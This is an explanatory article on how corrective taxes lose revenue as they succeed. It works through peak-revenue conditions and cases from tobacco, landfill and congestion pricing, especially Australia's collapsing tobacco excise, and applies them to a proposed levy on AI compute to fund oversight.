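# How corrective levies lose revenue as they work, and what this means for a levy on AI compute

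## What a corrective levy is, and the two things asked of it

A corrective levy is a tax on an activity that harms people who take no part in it. It adds the cost of that harm to the price of the activity, so that people do less of it. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Cecil Pigou. Taxes on tobacco, motor fuel, carbon emissions and landfill all have this purpose at least in part, and they also raise money for governments. The two results conflict, because people who smoke less also pay less tobacco tax. Recent proposals to tax the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) have the same two aims. The levy would pay for public oversight of AI and slow the training of the most powerful systems.

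### External costs and Pigou's remedy

A driver who enters central Manhattan at rush hour pays for fuel and parking but, without a charge, pays nothing for delaying everyone else on the road. That delay is an external cost, meaning a harm that falls on people outside the decision that causes it. New York began to charge for it in January 2025. The toll is up to $9 for most drivers who go south of 60th Street, according to Trains' *New York, MTA say first year of congestion pricing is a success*. CBS News' *Gov. Kathy Hochul, NYC Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrate 1 year* cites figures from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's transit, showing that traffic in the zone has since fallen by 11%. The toll also raised over $550 million net in its first year, which, according to the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit*, allows the agency to go ahead with $15 billion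 of transit projects. If revenue moves roughly in step with traffic, the toll would have raised about $618 million had traffic not fallen, so by this rough estimate its success in reducing traffic costs the agency nearly $70 million a year.

The general remedy goes back to Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920. Pigou looked for cases where an investment's return to the investor differs from its return to society as a whole. Factory smoke damages buildings and adds to the neighbours' laundry bills, cars wear out the roads, and the sale of alcohol makes more police and prisons necessary. The buyer and seller cannot fix this by changing their contract, because the harm falls on someone who is not a party to it. The state can, by using "bounties and taxes" to reward activities that benefit outsiders and discourage those that hurt them. One of Pigou's examples was the British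 petrol duty and motor-car licence tax, whose proceeds went to the roads. He thought it a very incomplete application of the principle, but it already used a charge for damage to pay for repairs.

In the modern textbook version, the tax on each unit should equal the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit does to others. In *Global Excise Tax Application and Trends*, a survey for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, Hoffer gives the example of a gallon of petrol that does $1 of harm to others and so should carry a $1 tax.

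An invented example shows why that rate is the right one. Suppose that a town's drivers buy 1,000 gallons a day at $3 a gallon, and that a $1 tax raises the price to $4 and cuts their purchases to 800. The 200 gallons they give up were worth between $3 and $4 each to them, but each cost society $4, counting $3 to supply it and $1 of harm. Giving them up is therefore a net gain, of about $100 a day if demand falls along a straight line. The other 800 gallons are worth at least $4 each to the people who still buy them, so cutting those too would bring no net gain. The tax on them raises $800 a day. Fullerton, Leicester and Smith work through the same reasoning in *Environmental Taxes*, a chapter for a review of the British tax system, using a diagram that shows the revenue and the gain from less pollution as two separate areas.

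A levy at Pigou's rate therefore leaves some activity to tax, and so some revenue, for as long as anyone values the activity above its full cost. But setting that rate requires an estimate of the harm. Hoffer points out that such estimates often vary widely even where everyone agrees that the harm exists, and that new products may have no estimates at all. Governments sometimes choose a rate to bring the activity down to a target quantity instead. Britain first set its Landfill Tax, a charge on burying waste, at the best estimate of the damage, and then raised it steeply. Fullerton and his co-authors interpret the increases as a way to meet European landfill targets, which they thought were stricter than the environmental costs justified. A government that sets its rate to meet a target cannot be sure that much of the taxed activity will remain.

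### Base, rate and response

The tax base is the quantity or value to which the rate applies. In the petrol example the base is 800 gallons, the rate is $1 a gallon, and the revenue is one multiplied by the other. Base erosion means a fall in the base, whatever its cause. (Tax lawyers use the phrase for companies that shift profits abroad, which is a different matter.)

How far the tax shrinks the base depends on the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. Elasticity is strictly negative, since people buy less when the price goes up, but it is easier to give it as a positive number. The drivers in the example cut their purchases by a fifth when the price rose by a third, so their elasticity is about 0.6. Economists call demand inelastic when the figure is below one and elastic when it is above one.

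However, people respond to the whole price, and the tax is only part of it. Here the tax is $1 of the $4 price, so the tax share is 25%. If sellers pass the tax on in full, raising it by a tenth raises the price of this petrol by only 2.5%. If the tax share were 80%, the same increase would raise the price by 8%, and buyers would respond far more strongly. This is why revenue can climb for a long time as a government raises the rate, before it peaks and further increases bring in less.

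It also matters whether the government sets the tax per unit or as a percentage of value. Suppose the cost of supplying petrol halves, from $3 to $1.50 a gallon. A tax of $1 a gallon stays at $1, while a tax of one third of the pre-tax price drops to 50 cents, although each gallon does as much harm as before. Inflation, however, erodes the real value of a per-unit tax unless the government keeps raising it. Hoffer prefers per-unit taxes for most harmful goods, because the damage from smoking depends on the number of cigarettes and hardly at all on their price. He makes an exception for sports betting, where the size of the bet is the best measure of the potential harm.

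The British tax on plastic packaging shows that a levy's base can shrink while its rate rises. The tax applies to each tonne of packaging with too little recycled plastic. The trade site Packaging Gateway reports that the rate rose from £217.85 to £223.69 a tonne for the financial year 2025–26. Revenue nevertheless fell from £261 million to £250 million because the base shrank. According to *Plastic Packaging Tax revenue continues ‘gradual decline’ in 2025/26*, it went from 1.194 to 1.107 million tonnes, a drop of about 7%. The official figures do not separate the effect of the tax from other influences on what manufacturers produce and importers bring in, so they do not show how much of the decline the tax caused.

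A tax base can also shrink through leakage, which is when the activity continues but moves out of reach of the tax, for example to illegal sales or to another country. The Landfill Tax is a well-documented case. According to the National Audit Office's *Environmental tax measures* (2021), the Treasury raised the standard rate by 700% in real terms between 1998 and 2014. The increase contributed to a 65% fall in waste going to landfill and a doubling of revenue, but it also made evasion profitable. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), estimated that in 2018–19 it lost £275 million, or 28% of the tax due, to misdescribed waste and unauthorised sites. That estimate excludes fly-tipping and illegal exports.

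When a firm recycles its waste, the government loses the tax on it but gets the result it wanted. If the firm dumps the waste illegally instead, the government gets neither the revenue nor the result. This can be worse than having no tax, because a tonne dumped illegally may do far more damage than a tonne taken to a proper site, as Fullerton and colleagues observe of toxic waste.

### Raising money and changing behaviour

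Pigou also prompted the classic answer to the different question of how a government should tax goods if it only wants to raise money. *In Praise of Frank Ramsey* recounts that Pigou put the problem to Frank Ramsey, a young Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, who published his solution in 1927. Taxes on goods distort what people buy, and Ramsey looked for the set of taxes that would raise a given sum with the least loss of welfare. For very small taxes, in the wording that Prosper Australia quotes, the percentage tax on each good should be "proportional to the sum of the reciprocals of its supply and demand elasticities". If producers can supply any amount at a constant cost, the supply term drops out. A good with a demand elasticity of 0.2 should then be taxed at five times the rate of a good with an elasticity of 1. Textbooks usually shorten this to a rule that the less buyers respond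 to price, the higher the tax should be. Prosper Australia correctly objects that the short version leaves out supply, but the omission does not change the point about buyers.

A purchase that a revenue tax prevents is a pure loss, because the buyer goes without something worth more to them than it cost to make, and the treasury collects nothing. The best thing to tax for revenue is therefore something people will keep buying at almost any price.

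A corrective levy is meant to prevent purchases that would harm other people more than they benefit the buyer. If nobody responds, the levy raises a lot of money and the harm continues, although the government can at least compensate the victims. If everybody responds by giving up the activity, the harm and the revenue both end. Real levies fall between these extremes, and the more elastic demand is, the more harm a levy prevents and the less money it raises.

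Governments know the difference between taxing to change behaviour and taxing to raise revenue, but still blur it. HM Treasury's *Definition of environmental tax published*, a notice of July 2012, reserved the name "environmental tax" for taxes whose primary objective is to change behaviour. It excluded fuel duty because that tax exists to raise revenue. Yet ministers wanted the definition to measure progress on a pledge to raise a larger proportion of revenue from environmental taxes, and a tax that changes behaviour enough will not help meet that pledge. The same notice included an official forecast that Landfill Tax receipts would rise to £1.6 billion by 2015–16. Receipts had reached £1.189 billion in 2013–14, according to *Landfill tax receipts continue downward trend in 2022/23*, and then nearly halved over the following decade as more plants that burn waste for energy opened. By 2024–25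 they were down to £486 million, according to HMRC's *Environmental Taxes Bulletin commentary (March 2026)*. Part of that fall is an accounting change, because Scotland and Wales took over the tax on their own territory during those years.

Fullerton and his co-authors suspect that the worry about such erosion "has been greatly overstated". They argue that people respond to every tax, including taxes on income, and that demand for a commodity such as energy may respond less than many other tax bases do. That is a fair answer where demand is inelastic, but not where a government has chosen the rate to bring about a large reduction in what it taxes.

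### One levy on compute

Compute is computing power, which specialised chips supply and engineers measure in arithmetic operations. AI developers need it to train a model on large amounts of data, and again each time a user sends the finished model a query (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Frontier training is the training of the most capable models, which uses the most compute. An oversight body is a public or international institution that would inspect, evaluate or verify AI development. The United States has not settled what form such a body would take. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm King & Spalding, describes an industry proposal for a self-regulator like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, and a package of bills that would make federal oversight of frontier models compulsory.

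A compute levy would charge for computing power per operation, per chip or as a share of spending. There are reasons to use one levy for both correction and revenue. If frontier training puts the public at risk, the developer does not bear all of that risk, and Pigou's argument for a tax applies. The same developers spend heavily on compute, so taxing it looks like a natural way to pay for inspectors. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private firms for AI talent and that much of the capacity for oversight lacks funds. *Data Taxation*, an earlier proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would tax training data both to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and to raise money that could support safety research.

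Matching the rate to the harm would be harder for AI compute than for petrol. A reader of *Data Taxation* commented that the first company to advance the frontier creates a large risk, while companies that later train similar models add less. If so, the marginal external cost of an operation depends on who performs it and when, and a flat charge per operation would be too low for the leader and too high for the followers.

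The revenue aim is also disputed. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on the AI sector to provide a "steady source of revenue" for oversight. They also call taxation "a particularly effective corrective tool", but a levy that was effective in that way would shrink its own base unless something else kept the base growing. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a commentary for the Tax Policy Center, an American research group, Gordon and Patel argue that the two objectives "pull in opposite directions". They say a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI down.

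The choice was less stark with the Landfill Tax. For sixteen years, the amount of waste buried fell while revenue rose, because the rate rose faster than the base fell. How far the two aims conflict depends on how high the rate goes and how strongly developers respond. For a compute levy, the question is whether slowing frontier training would destroy the revenue meant for oversight, and if so, at what point.

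## How revenue rises, peaks and falls

The revenue from a per-unit levy is R = t × Q, where t is the levy on each unit and Q is the number of units that people still buy. For a small increase in t, revenue grows if t rises by a larger percentage than Q falls, and shrinks if Q falls by a larger percentage.

### Where the peak lies

Suppose that sellers pass the levy on in full, so that the price is the cost of production plus t. With a tax share of s and a price elasticity of ε, a 1% increase in the levy then raises the price by s per cent and cuts purchases by ε × s per cent. Revenue rises while that figure is below one, and it peaks where

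elasticity × tax share = 1.

Differentiating R with respect to t gives the same answer, since dR/dt = Q × (1 − ε × s). A higher levy raises revenue as long as the elasticity is below 4 when tax is a quarter of the price, or below 1.25 when tax is four fifths of it.

Tobacconomics' *Tobacco Taxes & Government Revenues*, a 2018 brief from a research programme at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gives an example in which a unit of tobacco costs $1, including 37 cents of tax, and people buy 1,000 units. If the tax doubles and the elasticity is 0.6, the price rises by 37%, sales fall to 778 units and revenue rises from $370 to about $576. Doubling the tax would raise revenue at any elasticity below about 1.35. A small increase from the same starting point would raise revenue at any elasticity below 2.7, which is one divided by 0.37.

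When a tax increase raises the price, buyers' total spending starts to fall once elasticity passes one, but tax revenue peaks at a higher elasticity because the treasury collects only part of that spending. Hoffer's *Are Tobacco Taxes Still a Reliable Source of Revenue?* states the common rule that revenue itself falls once elasticity passes one, which puts the peak too early. In Britain, the duty on a packet of 20 cigarettes is £7.07 plus 16.5% of the retail price, according to *Tobacco duties* (2025), a guide by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's official fiscal forecaster. Value added tax comes on top. If the packet sells for £16, the taxes add up to about £12.40, or 77% of the price, and their combined revenue peaks at an elasticity of about 1.3. Hoffer cites estimates for Britain by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which found an elasticity of 1.01 using data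 that go back more than 20 years and 2.61 using only the most recent years. A further tax increase would still raise revenue at 1.01, contrary to Hoffer's rule, but would lose a good deal at 2.61.

In a simulation for cigarettes in Argentina in 2016, which Tobacconomics reports, revenue was highest with tax at 87% of the price. The government raised the share that year from 68.6% to 79.1%, and the extra revenue in 2017 was $1.1 billion, close to the $1 billion a year that the model predicted. The model therefore predicted revenue well on the rising side of the curve, but its peak is an extrapolation because the government stopped well short of 87%.

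The peak also moves if sellers raise prices by more or less than the tax increase. *Tobacco Taxes and Public Policy to Discourage Smoking*, by Evans, Ringel and Stech, found that American smokers paid 100% of cigarette tax increases. *Excise Taxes, Consumer Demand, Over-Shifting, and Tax Revenue*, by Dutkowsky and Sullivan (2014), cites several studies in which the price rose by more than the tax, mostly by $1.02 to $1.18 for each extra dollar, and others in which it rose by less. If the price rises by ρ for each extra unit of tax, revenue peaks where elasticity × tax share × ρ equals one. When ρ is above one, which economists call over-shifting, revenue therefore peaks at a lower tax share.

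Dutkowsky and Sullivan's own formula gives an even lower peak. In their model of competing shops, revenue is highest at a tax share of (b − 1)/b², where b is the elasticity that a single shop faces. This share never exceeds 25%, and it is about 8% for a pass-through of 1.1. However, a shop's customers are sensitive to its prices largely because they can go to another shop, and switching shops doesn't avoid the tax if every shop has to charge it. For the whole cigarette market, they cite an elasticity of about 0.4, so the formula probably puts the peak for cigarettes far too low.

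### Why a rising rate is not enough to lower revenue

As long as production costs something, tax is always less than the whole price. If the elasticity stayed at 0.5 at every price, elasticity times tax's share of the price would therefore always be below 0.5, and revenue would rise without limit as the tax increased, never reaching a peak. The same is true of any constant elasticity below one, and most published estimates for cigarettes are below one. Tobacconomics gives about 0.4 for high-income countries and 0.4 to 0.8 for poorer ones, and Evans and his co-authors found 0.30 to 0.50 in the United States.

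Revenue has nevertheless fallen in countries that kept raising their rates. Hoffer reports that Ireland, which has the highest cigarette tax in the European Union, raised it by more than 300% over 25 years and collected less in 2024 than in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation. Since the rate more than quadrupled, the taxed base must have shrunk by more than three quarters. Rate increases alone could not have caused this if elasticity had stayed constant and below one. Smokers must have become more responsive to price, reduced their demand for other reasons, or switched to cigarettes not taxed in Ireland.

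Hoffer gives two reasons why buyers become more responsive to price. First, if each price rise cuts sales by the same number of units, the percentage drop grows as the market shrinks. Losing a million units is a 10% drop in a market of 10 million but a 50% drop in a market of 2 million. Second, substitutes appear over time, and a smoker who can buy a vape has less reason to keep buying expensive cigarettes. Revenue forecasts for a proposed increase in the EU's minimum cigarette tax depend heavily on how responsive buyers are assumed to be. EU estimates assume an average elasticity of 0.54 and predict an extra €13.7 billion, but Hoffer calculates that revenue would fall by €8 billion if the elasticity were 1.5.

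### A worked example

A hypothetical good costs 20 a unit to produce, and each unit does 60 of harm to other people. Demand is 100 minus the price. With a tax of t per unit, the price is 20 + t, people buy 80 − t units, and revenue is t × (80 − t). In the table, net benefit is what the units are worth to their buyers, minus production costs and the harm to others.

| Tax | Price | Units bought | Revenue | Harm to others | Net benefit |
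|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 4,800 | −1,600 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 | 3,600 | −600 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 3,000 | −250 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 70 | 30 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 150 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 200 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at 1,600 with a tax of 40. Tax is then two thirds of the price and the elasticity is 1.5, so their product is one, as the peak condition requires. Pigou's rate, which equals the marginal external cost, is 60. It cuts purchases to 20 units and raises 1,200, a quarter less than the peak. A treasury that needed 1,500 could set the tax at 30 or 50, but 60 would raise too little. With a tax of 30, people would buy two and a half times as many units as they should.

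With a less harmful good, the treasury would err in the other direction. If each unit did only 20 of harm, the corrective tax would be 20 and would also raise 1,200, this time on 60 units. A treasury that needed 1,500 would have to tax the good more heavily than the harm justified. The corrective rate lies beyond the revenue peak only if the harm is more than 40 a unit, twice the cost of production. In *Excise Taxation for Domestic Resource Mobilization*, a survey of taxes on particular goods, Cnossen (2020) thinks that the efficient rate is generally below the one that maximises revenue. That may well be true of most goods that governments tax today, but it depends on the size of the harm.

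Raising the tax from 40 to 60 reduces revenue by 400 but leaves society better off by 200. Buyers give up 20 units that they valued at between 60 and 80 each, or 1,400 in total. Those units cost 400 to produce and did 1,200 of harm, so giving them up saves 1,600. The lost revenue is not part of this calculation because buyers keep the money that the treasury does not collect. A government that has to replace the revenue with another tax does incur a cost, and the literature on the double dividend examines how far that should change the rate.

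A levy can benefit society while weakening public finances in more than one way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for the US Congress, has examined a higher federal tobacco tax. It expects less smoking to reduce revenue from the tax and improve health. Healthier people at first cost federal health programmes less. They also live longer, which is a benefit of the tax even though it erodes that saving.

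### Four causes of falling revenue

Society gains from a fall in revenue only if the harm falls too, and that depends on why the revenue fell. Revenue can fall for four reasons, and more than one can apply at the same time.

The levy itself has succeeded only if people do less of the taxed activity because the tax has made it more expensive.

Demand may also fall for reasons other than the tax, such as a new technology, a change in social norms or a ban. The harm usually falls too, but it would have fallen without the levy. The OBR attributes the recent faster decline of British smoking partly to changing attitudes and the popularity of e-cigarettes. It also expects the ban on selling tobacco to anyone born since the start of 2009 to reduce revenue by £0.1 billion a year by 2029–30. The effects of such changes are hard to separate from those of the tax, since the high price of cigarettes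 is one reason smokers try e-cigarettes.

Leakage lowers revenue even though the activity continues. British tobacco receipts were unexpectedly strong during the Covid-19 pandemic, in part because travel restrictions kept people from buying cigarettes abroad. The OBR has since concluded that the gain was temporary. In 2018 Tobacconomics cited Australia as a country where higher taxes kept raising more money, but Australia's tobacco excise revenue has since collapsed as illegal sales grew, according to the Centre for Independent Studies (2025), an Australian think tank.

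Finally, the government may let inflation erode a per-unit rate, as Britain has done by freezing its fuel duty. In South Africa the real tax on a packet of cigarettes fell in the 1970s and 1980s, and Tobacconomics attributes a sharp fall in real revenue to this. As the levy weakens, buyers have less reason to cut back and the harm may grow. Cnossen recommends that governments adjust per-unit rates automatically for inflation.

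A fall in revenue therefore does not prove that the rate has passed its peak. Suppose a change in fashion lowers demand in the worked example from 100 minus the price to 80 minus the price. A tax of 20 now raises 800 instead of 1,200, but increasing it to 30 would raise 900. The British Treasury believes tobacco duty is in a similar position. Cash receipts from tobacco began to decline after 2011–12, yet Murray (2024), in *Tobacco*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, maintained that higher duties still increase receipts. That claim rests on the assumptions in the government's costings, and it would be wrong if the elasticity were close to 2.61.

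### Attributing a fall in the base

A simple decomposition separates changes in the rate from changes in the base:

change in log revenue = change in log rate + change in log base.

Logarithms are useful here because large percentage changes do not add up. In South Africa between 1990 and 2016, according to Tobacconomics, the real tax per packet rose by 537% and real revenue by 245%. In logarithms, the tax rate rose by 1.85 and revenue by 1.24, so the base, the number of packets taxed, must have fallen by 0.61, or about 46%.

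Erosion by inflation appears in the rate term only if revenue and the rate are both in real terms, because a frozen rate does not change in cash terms. The other three causes all affect the base, and analysts cannot distinguish them using tax records alone. To attribute a fall in the base to the levy, an analyst has to estimate how much people would have bought had the rate stayed the same.

According to Cole, in *Federal Tobacco Tax Revenues Are Declining*, the American federal tax on cigarettes went from $0.39 to $1.01 a packet in 2009, and federal tobacco tax revenue rose from $7.6 billion in 2008 to $17.1 billion in 2010. If nearly all of that revenue came from cigarettes, the number of packets taxed fell by about 13%. If a packet had cost $4.50 beforehand, the extra 62 cents raised the price by about 14%, which would reduce sales by 4% to 7% on the estimates of Evans and his co-authors.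 On these assumptions, the tax explains about a third to a half of the fall. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as an existing decline in smoking or a switch to products with a lower tax.

The result is only as reliable as the estimate of the elasticity. The most convincing estimates compare places where the tax rose with similar places where it did not, such as different American states. National figures are much less informative when the rate rises steadily. Britain has increased its cigarette duty faster than inflation in nearly every year since 2010, so the effect of the tax is hard to distinguish from a downward trend that would have happened anyway. The OBR's model includes an underlying trend, a price elasticity and an income elasticity, but the trend is partly a matter of judgement, and the OBR has had to make it steeper since 2016.

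Sales figures from just before and after a tax rise can also mislead. In the Philippines, where the lowest tax rates rose as much as elevenfold between 2012 and 2017, manufacturers increased production ahead of each rise. Taxed sales were therefore higher than consumption just before an increase and lower just after it, so comparing the two periods would exaggerate how much people had cut back.

To detect leakage, analysts need a measure of consumption that does not come from tax records, usually a survey. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, notes that legal tobacco sales in Britain have fallen by 52%, while every survey shows a much smaller fall in the number of smokers, and consumption per smoker has been stable. It concludes that the illegal market has grown enormously. The gap is strong evidence of leakage, but some of the missing sales may be legal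 purchases abroad, which resumed after the pandemic. Either way, the treasury loses the revenue even though those smokers have not quit.

### Short-run and long-run responses

People take time to respond to a tax. Smokers cut down slowly because they are addicted, and a teenager who never starts reduces cigarette sales for decades. Cnossen cites research in which young people respond about twice as strongly to price as adults do. In other markets, equipment delays the response, since owners often keep a machine until it wears out and consider the tax only when choosing a new one.

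Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, estimated that the long-run elasticity of demand for cigarettes is almost twice the short-run elasticity, and Evans and his co-authors put the ratio at 1.75. A higher tax therefore adds considerably less revenue in the long run than in the first year. Some of the initial gain remains if the long-run elasticity is still below one, but close to the revenue peak or beyond it, the gain can turn into a loss.

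Suppose the tax in the worked example rises from 40 to 60, and buyers make only half of their adjustment in the first year. They buy 30 units, and revenue rises from 1,600 to 1,800. Once they have fully adjusted, they buy 20 units, and revenue falls to 1,200. A finance minister who looked only at the first year would think the increase had succeeded. If buyers adjusted more slowly, revenue could stay above its original level for several years.

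Lee (1983), drawing on work with the economist James Buchanan, argues in *Constitutional Reform* that this delay may lead politicians to raise taxes past the long-run peak, because they care most about revenue that arrives before the next election. Going back is then hard, because a tax cut loses money at first and gains it only later. In the worked example, a treasury that set the tax each year to raise the most money that year would have no reason to move from a rate of about 53. It would collect about 1,420 a year, although a rate of 40 would eventually bring in 1,600. Lee had taxes on income and investment in mind, where a rate beyond the peak is plainly a mistake. A corrective levy set beyond the peak may not be a mistake, and in this example 53 is closer than 40 to the rate of 60 that the harm justifies.

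The delay is a problem for a public service that depends on the money. Congress raised the American cigarette tax in 2009 to help pay for children's health insurance. Revenue more than doubled by 2010, then began to fall while the rate stayed at $1.01 a pack.

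## Tobacco taxes: quitting, switching and illegal sales

Australia raised its tobacco tax steeply in the 2010s, and revenue climbed to a record while smoking declined. It kept raising the tax in the 2020s, and revenue fell by about three quarters in six years. Some smokers quit and some switched to vapes, but many now buy cigarettes from illegal sellers who pay no tax. British revenue has fallen more slowly, and the size of the illegal market there is disputed.

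### Australia on both sides of the peak

All tobacco sold legally in Australia is imported, and importers pay an excise on it when it enters the country. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the main increases: 25% in 2010, 12.5% a year from 2013 to 2020, and 5% a year from 2023 to 2025. Until 2020 the tax reduced smoking and raised money. Daily smoking fell from 15.0% of the population in 2010 to 8.3% in 2022–23, and receipts peaked at A$16.3 billion in 2019–20, according to the news agency AAP.

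Household spending followed the same pattern over a longer period. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, reports that average household spending on tobacco more than doubled in the 30 years from 1984. But by 2015–16 households were buying only about an eighth as much tobacco as in 1984. These figures cover spending, not tax revenue, but revenue grows faster than spending when tax makes up a growing share of the price.

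In countries with lower tobacco taxes, raising the tax may still increase revenue. *Taxing tobacco for better health and higher public revenues* simulates raising Serbia's per-unit cigarette excise by 15% a year for two years. In the model, prices rise by 10–11% each year, sales fall by about 5%, and excise revenue grows by about 7%. These results imply an elasticity of a little under 0.5.

Australia's tobacco tax revenue has kept falling since its peak. Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis* gives the receipts up to 2024–25. The later figures are forecasts from the May 2026 federal budget, as reported in Shteyman's *Up in smoke* and *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*.

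| Financial year | Tobacco excise (A$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 16.3 |
| 2022–23 | 12.6 |
| 2024–25 | 7.7 |
| 2025–26 | 4.1 (forecast) |
| 2029–30 | just over 2 (forecast) |

The tax rate rose throughout this period. Wang and colleagues put the excise on a cigarette at A$1.24 in 2023, and the *Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner Report 2024-25* (2025) puts it at just under A$1.50 from September 2025. (The government created the commissioner's post in 2024 to coordinate its response to the illegal trade.) If the forecast for 2025–26 is right, revenue fell by two thirds in three years while the rate rose by about a fifth, so the quantity of taxed tobacco must have fallen by about 73%.

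The Treasury did not forecast this. In March 2025 the Australian Government's *Statement 4*, one of that year's budget papers, cut expected tobacco receipts by A$6.9 billion over five years because of a weaker outlook for taxed sales. The mid-year update in December cut them by another A$8.2 billion, and the May 2026 budget cut them by a further A$8 billion. The December update had expected A$5.5 billion for 2025–26, a year already half over, and the May budget lowered that figure by about a quarter.

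### What the Parliamentary Budget Office assumes

The Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of policies for members of the Australian Parliament, published the assumptions of its nicotine model in September 2026. The model covers legal and illegal versions of factory-made cigarettes, loose tobacco, reusable vapes and disposable vapes. A legal cigarette costs A$2.29, made up of 53 cents for the product and A$1.76 in excise and goods and services tax (GST). An illegal cigarette costs 69 cents. Someone who smokes 13 cigarettes a day spends about A$10,900 a year at the legal price and A$3,300 at the illegal one.

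Tax is therefore about 77% of the legal price, and revenue peaks where the elasticity of legal demand is about 1.3. The PBO uses an own-price elasticity of 0.9. If legal sales responded only by that much, a 1% increase in the tax would raise the price by 0.77%, cut legal sales by 0.69% and increase revenue by about 0.3%. Australia's tax would still be below the level that maximises revenue.

In the model, however, that 0.9 determines only how much people consume of the product they already use. Switching between legal and illegal sellers has a separate figure, a cross-price elasticity of 1. Cross-price elasticity measures how demand for one product responds to the price of another. The PBO does not publish the combined response, but there are two plausible ways to work it out:

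- A 1% rise in the legal price might send 1% of legal buyers to illegal sellers. With the 0.9% drop in what the others smoke, legal sales would fall by about 1.9%.
- On the usual textbook definition, a 1% rise in the legal price makes illegal sales grow by 1%. The PBO assumes that about 75% of tobacco volume is illegal, which is three times the legal volume, so 1% of illegal sales is equal to 3% of legal sales. Legal sales would then fall by nearly 4%.

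Both results are well above 1.3, so on these assumptions raising the tax further would reduce revenue. On the textbook definition, the loss also gets larger as the illegal market grows, because the same percentage gain for illegal sellers takes a larger share of the remaining legal market.

The PBO warns that its costings are not forecasts and that its assumptions about the illegal market are highly uncertain. It adapted most of its elasticities from a 2018 analysis of American data and assumes that smokers take up to two years to adjust. It reports that studies that allow for switching between products and sellers have found elasticities as high as 1.477, well above traditional estimates. An elasticity that high would put Australia past the revenue peak even without a separate allowance for switching.

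Reversing the tax increases would not automatically restore revenue. The PBO assumes that people generally won't switch to a substitute that costs over 50% more than what they buy now. A smoker who pays 69 cents for an illegal cigarette would therefore generally pay no more than about A$1.04 for a legal one. If the government halved the tax and sellers passed on the whole cut, a legal cigarette would still cost A$1.41. Few smokers would return to legal sellers, and the government would collect half as much on each cigarette it still taxed.

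This helps explain why politicians propose such large cuts. The right-wing party One Nation wants to cut the excise by 75%, and a federal opposition task force called for a cut of up to 80%, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australian Party Calls for 80% Tobacco Tax Cut* (2026). At the PBO's prices, a 75% cut would bring a legal cigarette down to about A$1.01, just within the limit, but the tax on it would fall from A$1.76 to 48 cents. Legal sellers' share of the market would have to rise from 25% to about 92% for the tax to raise as much as before, assuming people smoked no more than they do now. After an 80% cut, the tax would raise less than before even if all sales were legal.

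A tax cut compares better if revenue is going to halve anyway, as the budget forecasts. A 75% cut would then break even if legal sellers held a little under half of today's market. Either way, the calculation assumes that illegal sellers don't respond to the cut. The PBO assumes the same for lack of information, although it notes that they may lower their prices to stay competitive.

The Australian government has rejected large cuts. The Straits Times' *Australia rejects far-right call to slash cigarette taxes by 75%* (2026) quotes the Assistant Treasurer, Daniel Mulino, who prefers stronger enforcement. Lachlan Vass of the research institute e61 told AAP that neither tax cuts nor enforcement would work alone. He thinks the excise gives criminals an incentive of A$30 a packet, but that their distribution networks are now too well established for a tax cut to dislodge them. He would cut the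 excise at least to its 2019 level and strengthen enforcement.

### How much of the fall was quitting

Australia's Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, has said he wants tobacco revenue to fall because people quit smoking, not because of organised crime. It has fallen for both reasons. A national household survey cited by the PBO found that the share of people aged 14 and over who smoked fell from 29.1% in 1993 to 7.8% in 2025. The survey asks people whether they smoke, so it includes those who buy illegally, provided they answer truthfully. It does not measure how much they smoke, and it cannot separate the effect of the tax from that of plain packaging, smoke-free laws and advertising campaigns. However, Wang and colleagues cite survey evidence that price mattered. The share of smokers motivated by cost to quit or cut down rose from 38.1% in 2007 to 56.8% in 2019.

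The evidence of leakage comes largely from wastewater, in which laboratories can detect substances that people excrete after consuming nicotine, whether or not anyone paid tax on the product. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (2026) uses samples from 60 treatment plants, which serve about 60% of the population. It estimates that nicotine consumption rose by almost 40% between 2017 and 2025, or 22% per person. Legal tobacco consumption fell to less than a third of its 2017 level. The illegal share of the total rose from 12% in 2017 to 80% in 2025.

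The Bureau's total includes vapes, nicotine pouches, gum and patches. Only pharmacies can legally sell vapes in Australia, so a smoker who switches from taxed cigarettes to vapes from a corner shop adds to the illegal share without buying any smuggled tobacco. For the narrower scope and earlier period that the ITEC Commissioner used, the Bureau estimates the illegal share at 69%, while the Commissioner estimated 50–60%. The Bureau also cannot tell whether more people are using nicotine or the same people are using more of it. It uses a statistical model to divide the total between products and describes the results as experimental.

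Nicotine in the sewers can therefore rise while smoking falls. Wang and colleagues tested this by also measuring anabasine, a chemical specific to tobacco. They found no significant change in total nicotine consumption between 2017 and 2023, but nicotine from tobacco fell by 28%. Smokers were quitting or moving to vapes and other products, whose share of nicotine consumption rose from about 5% to 26%.

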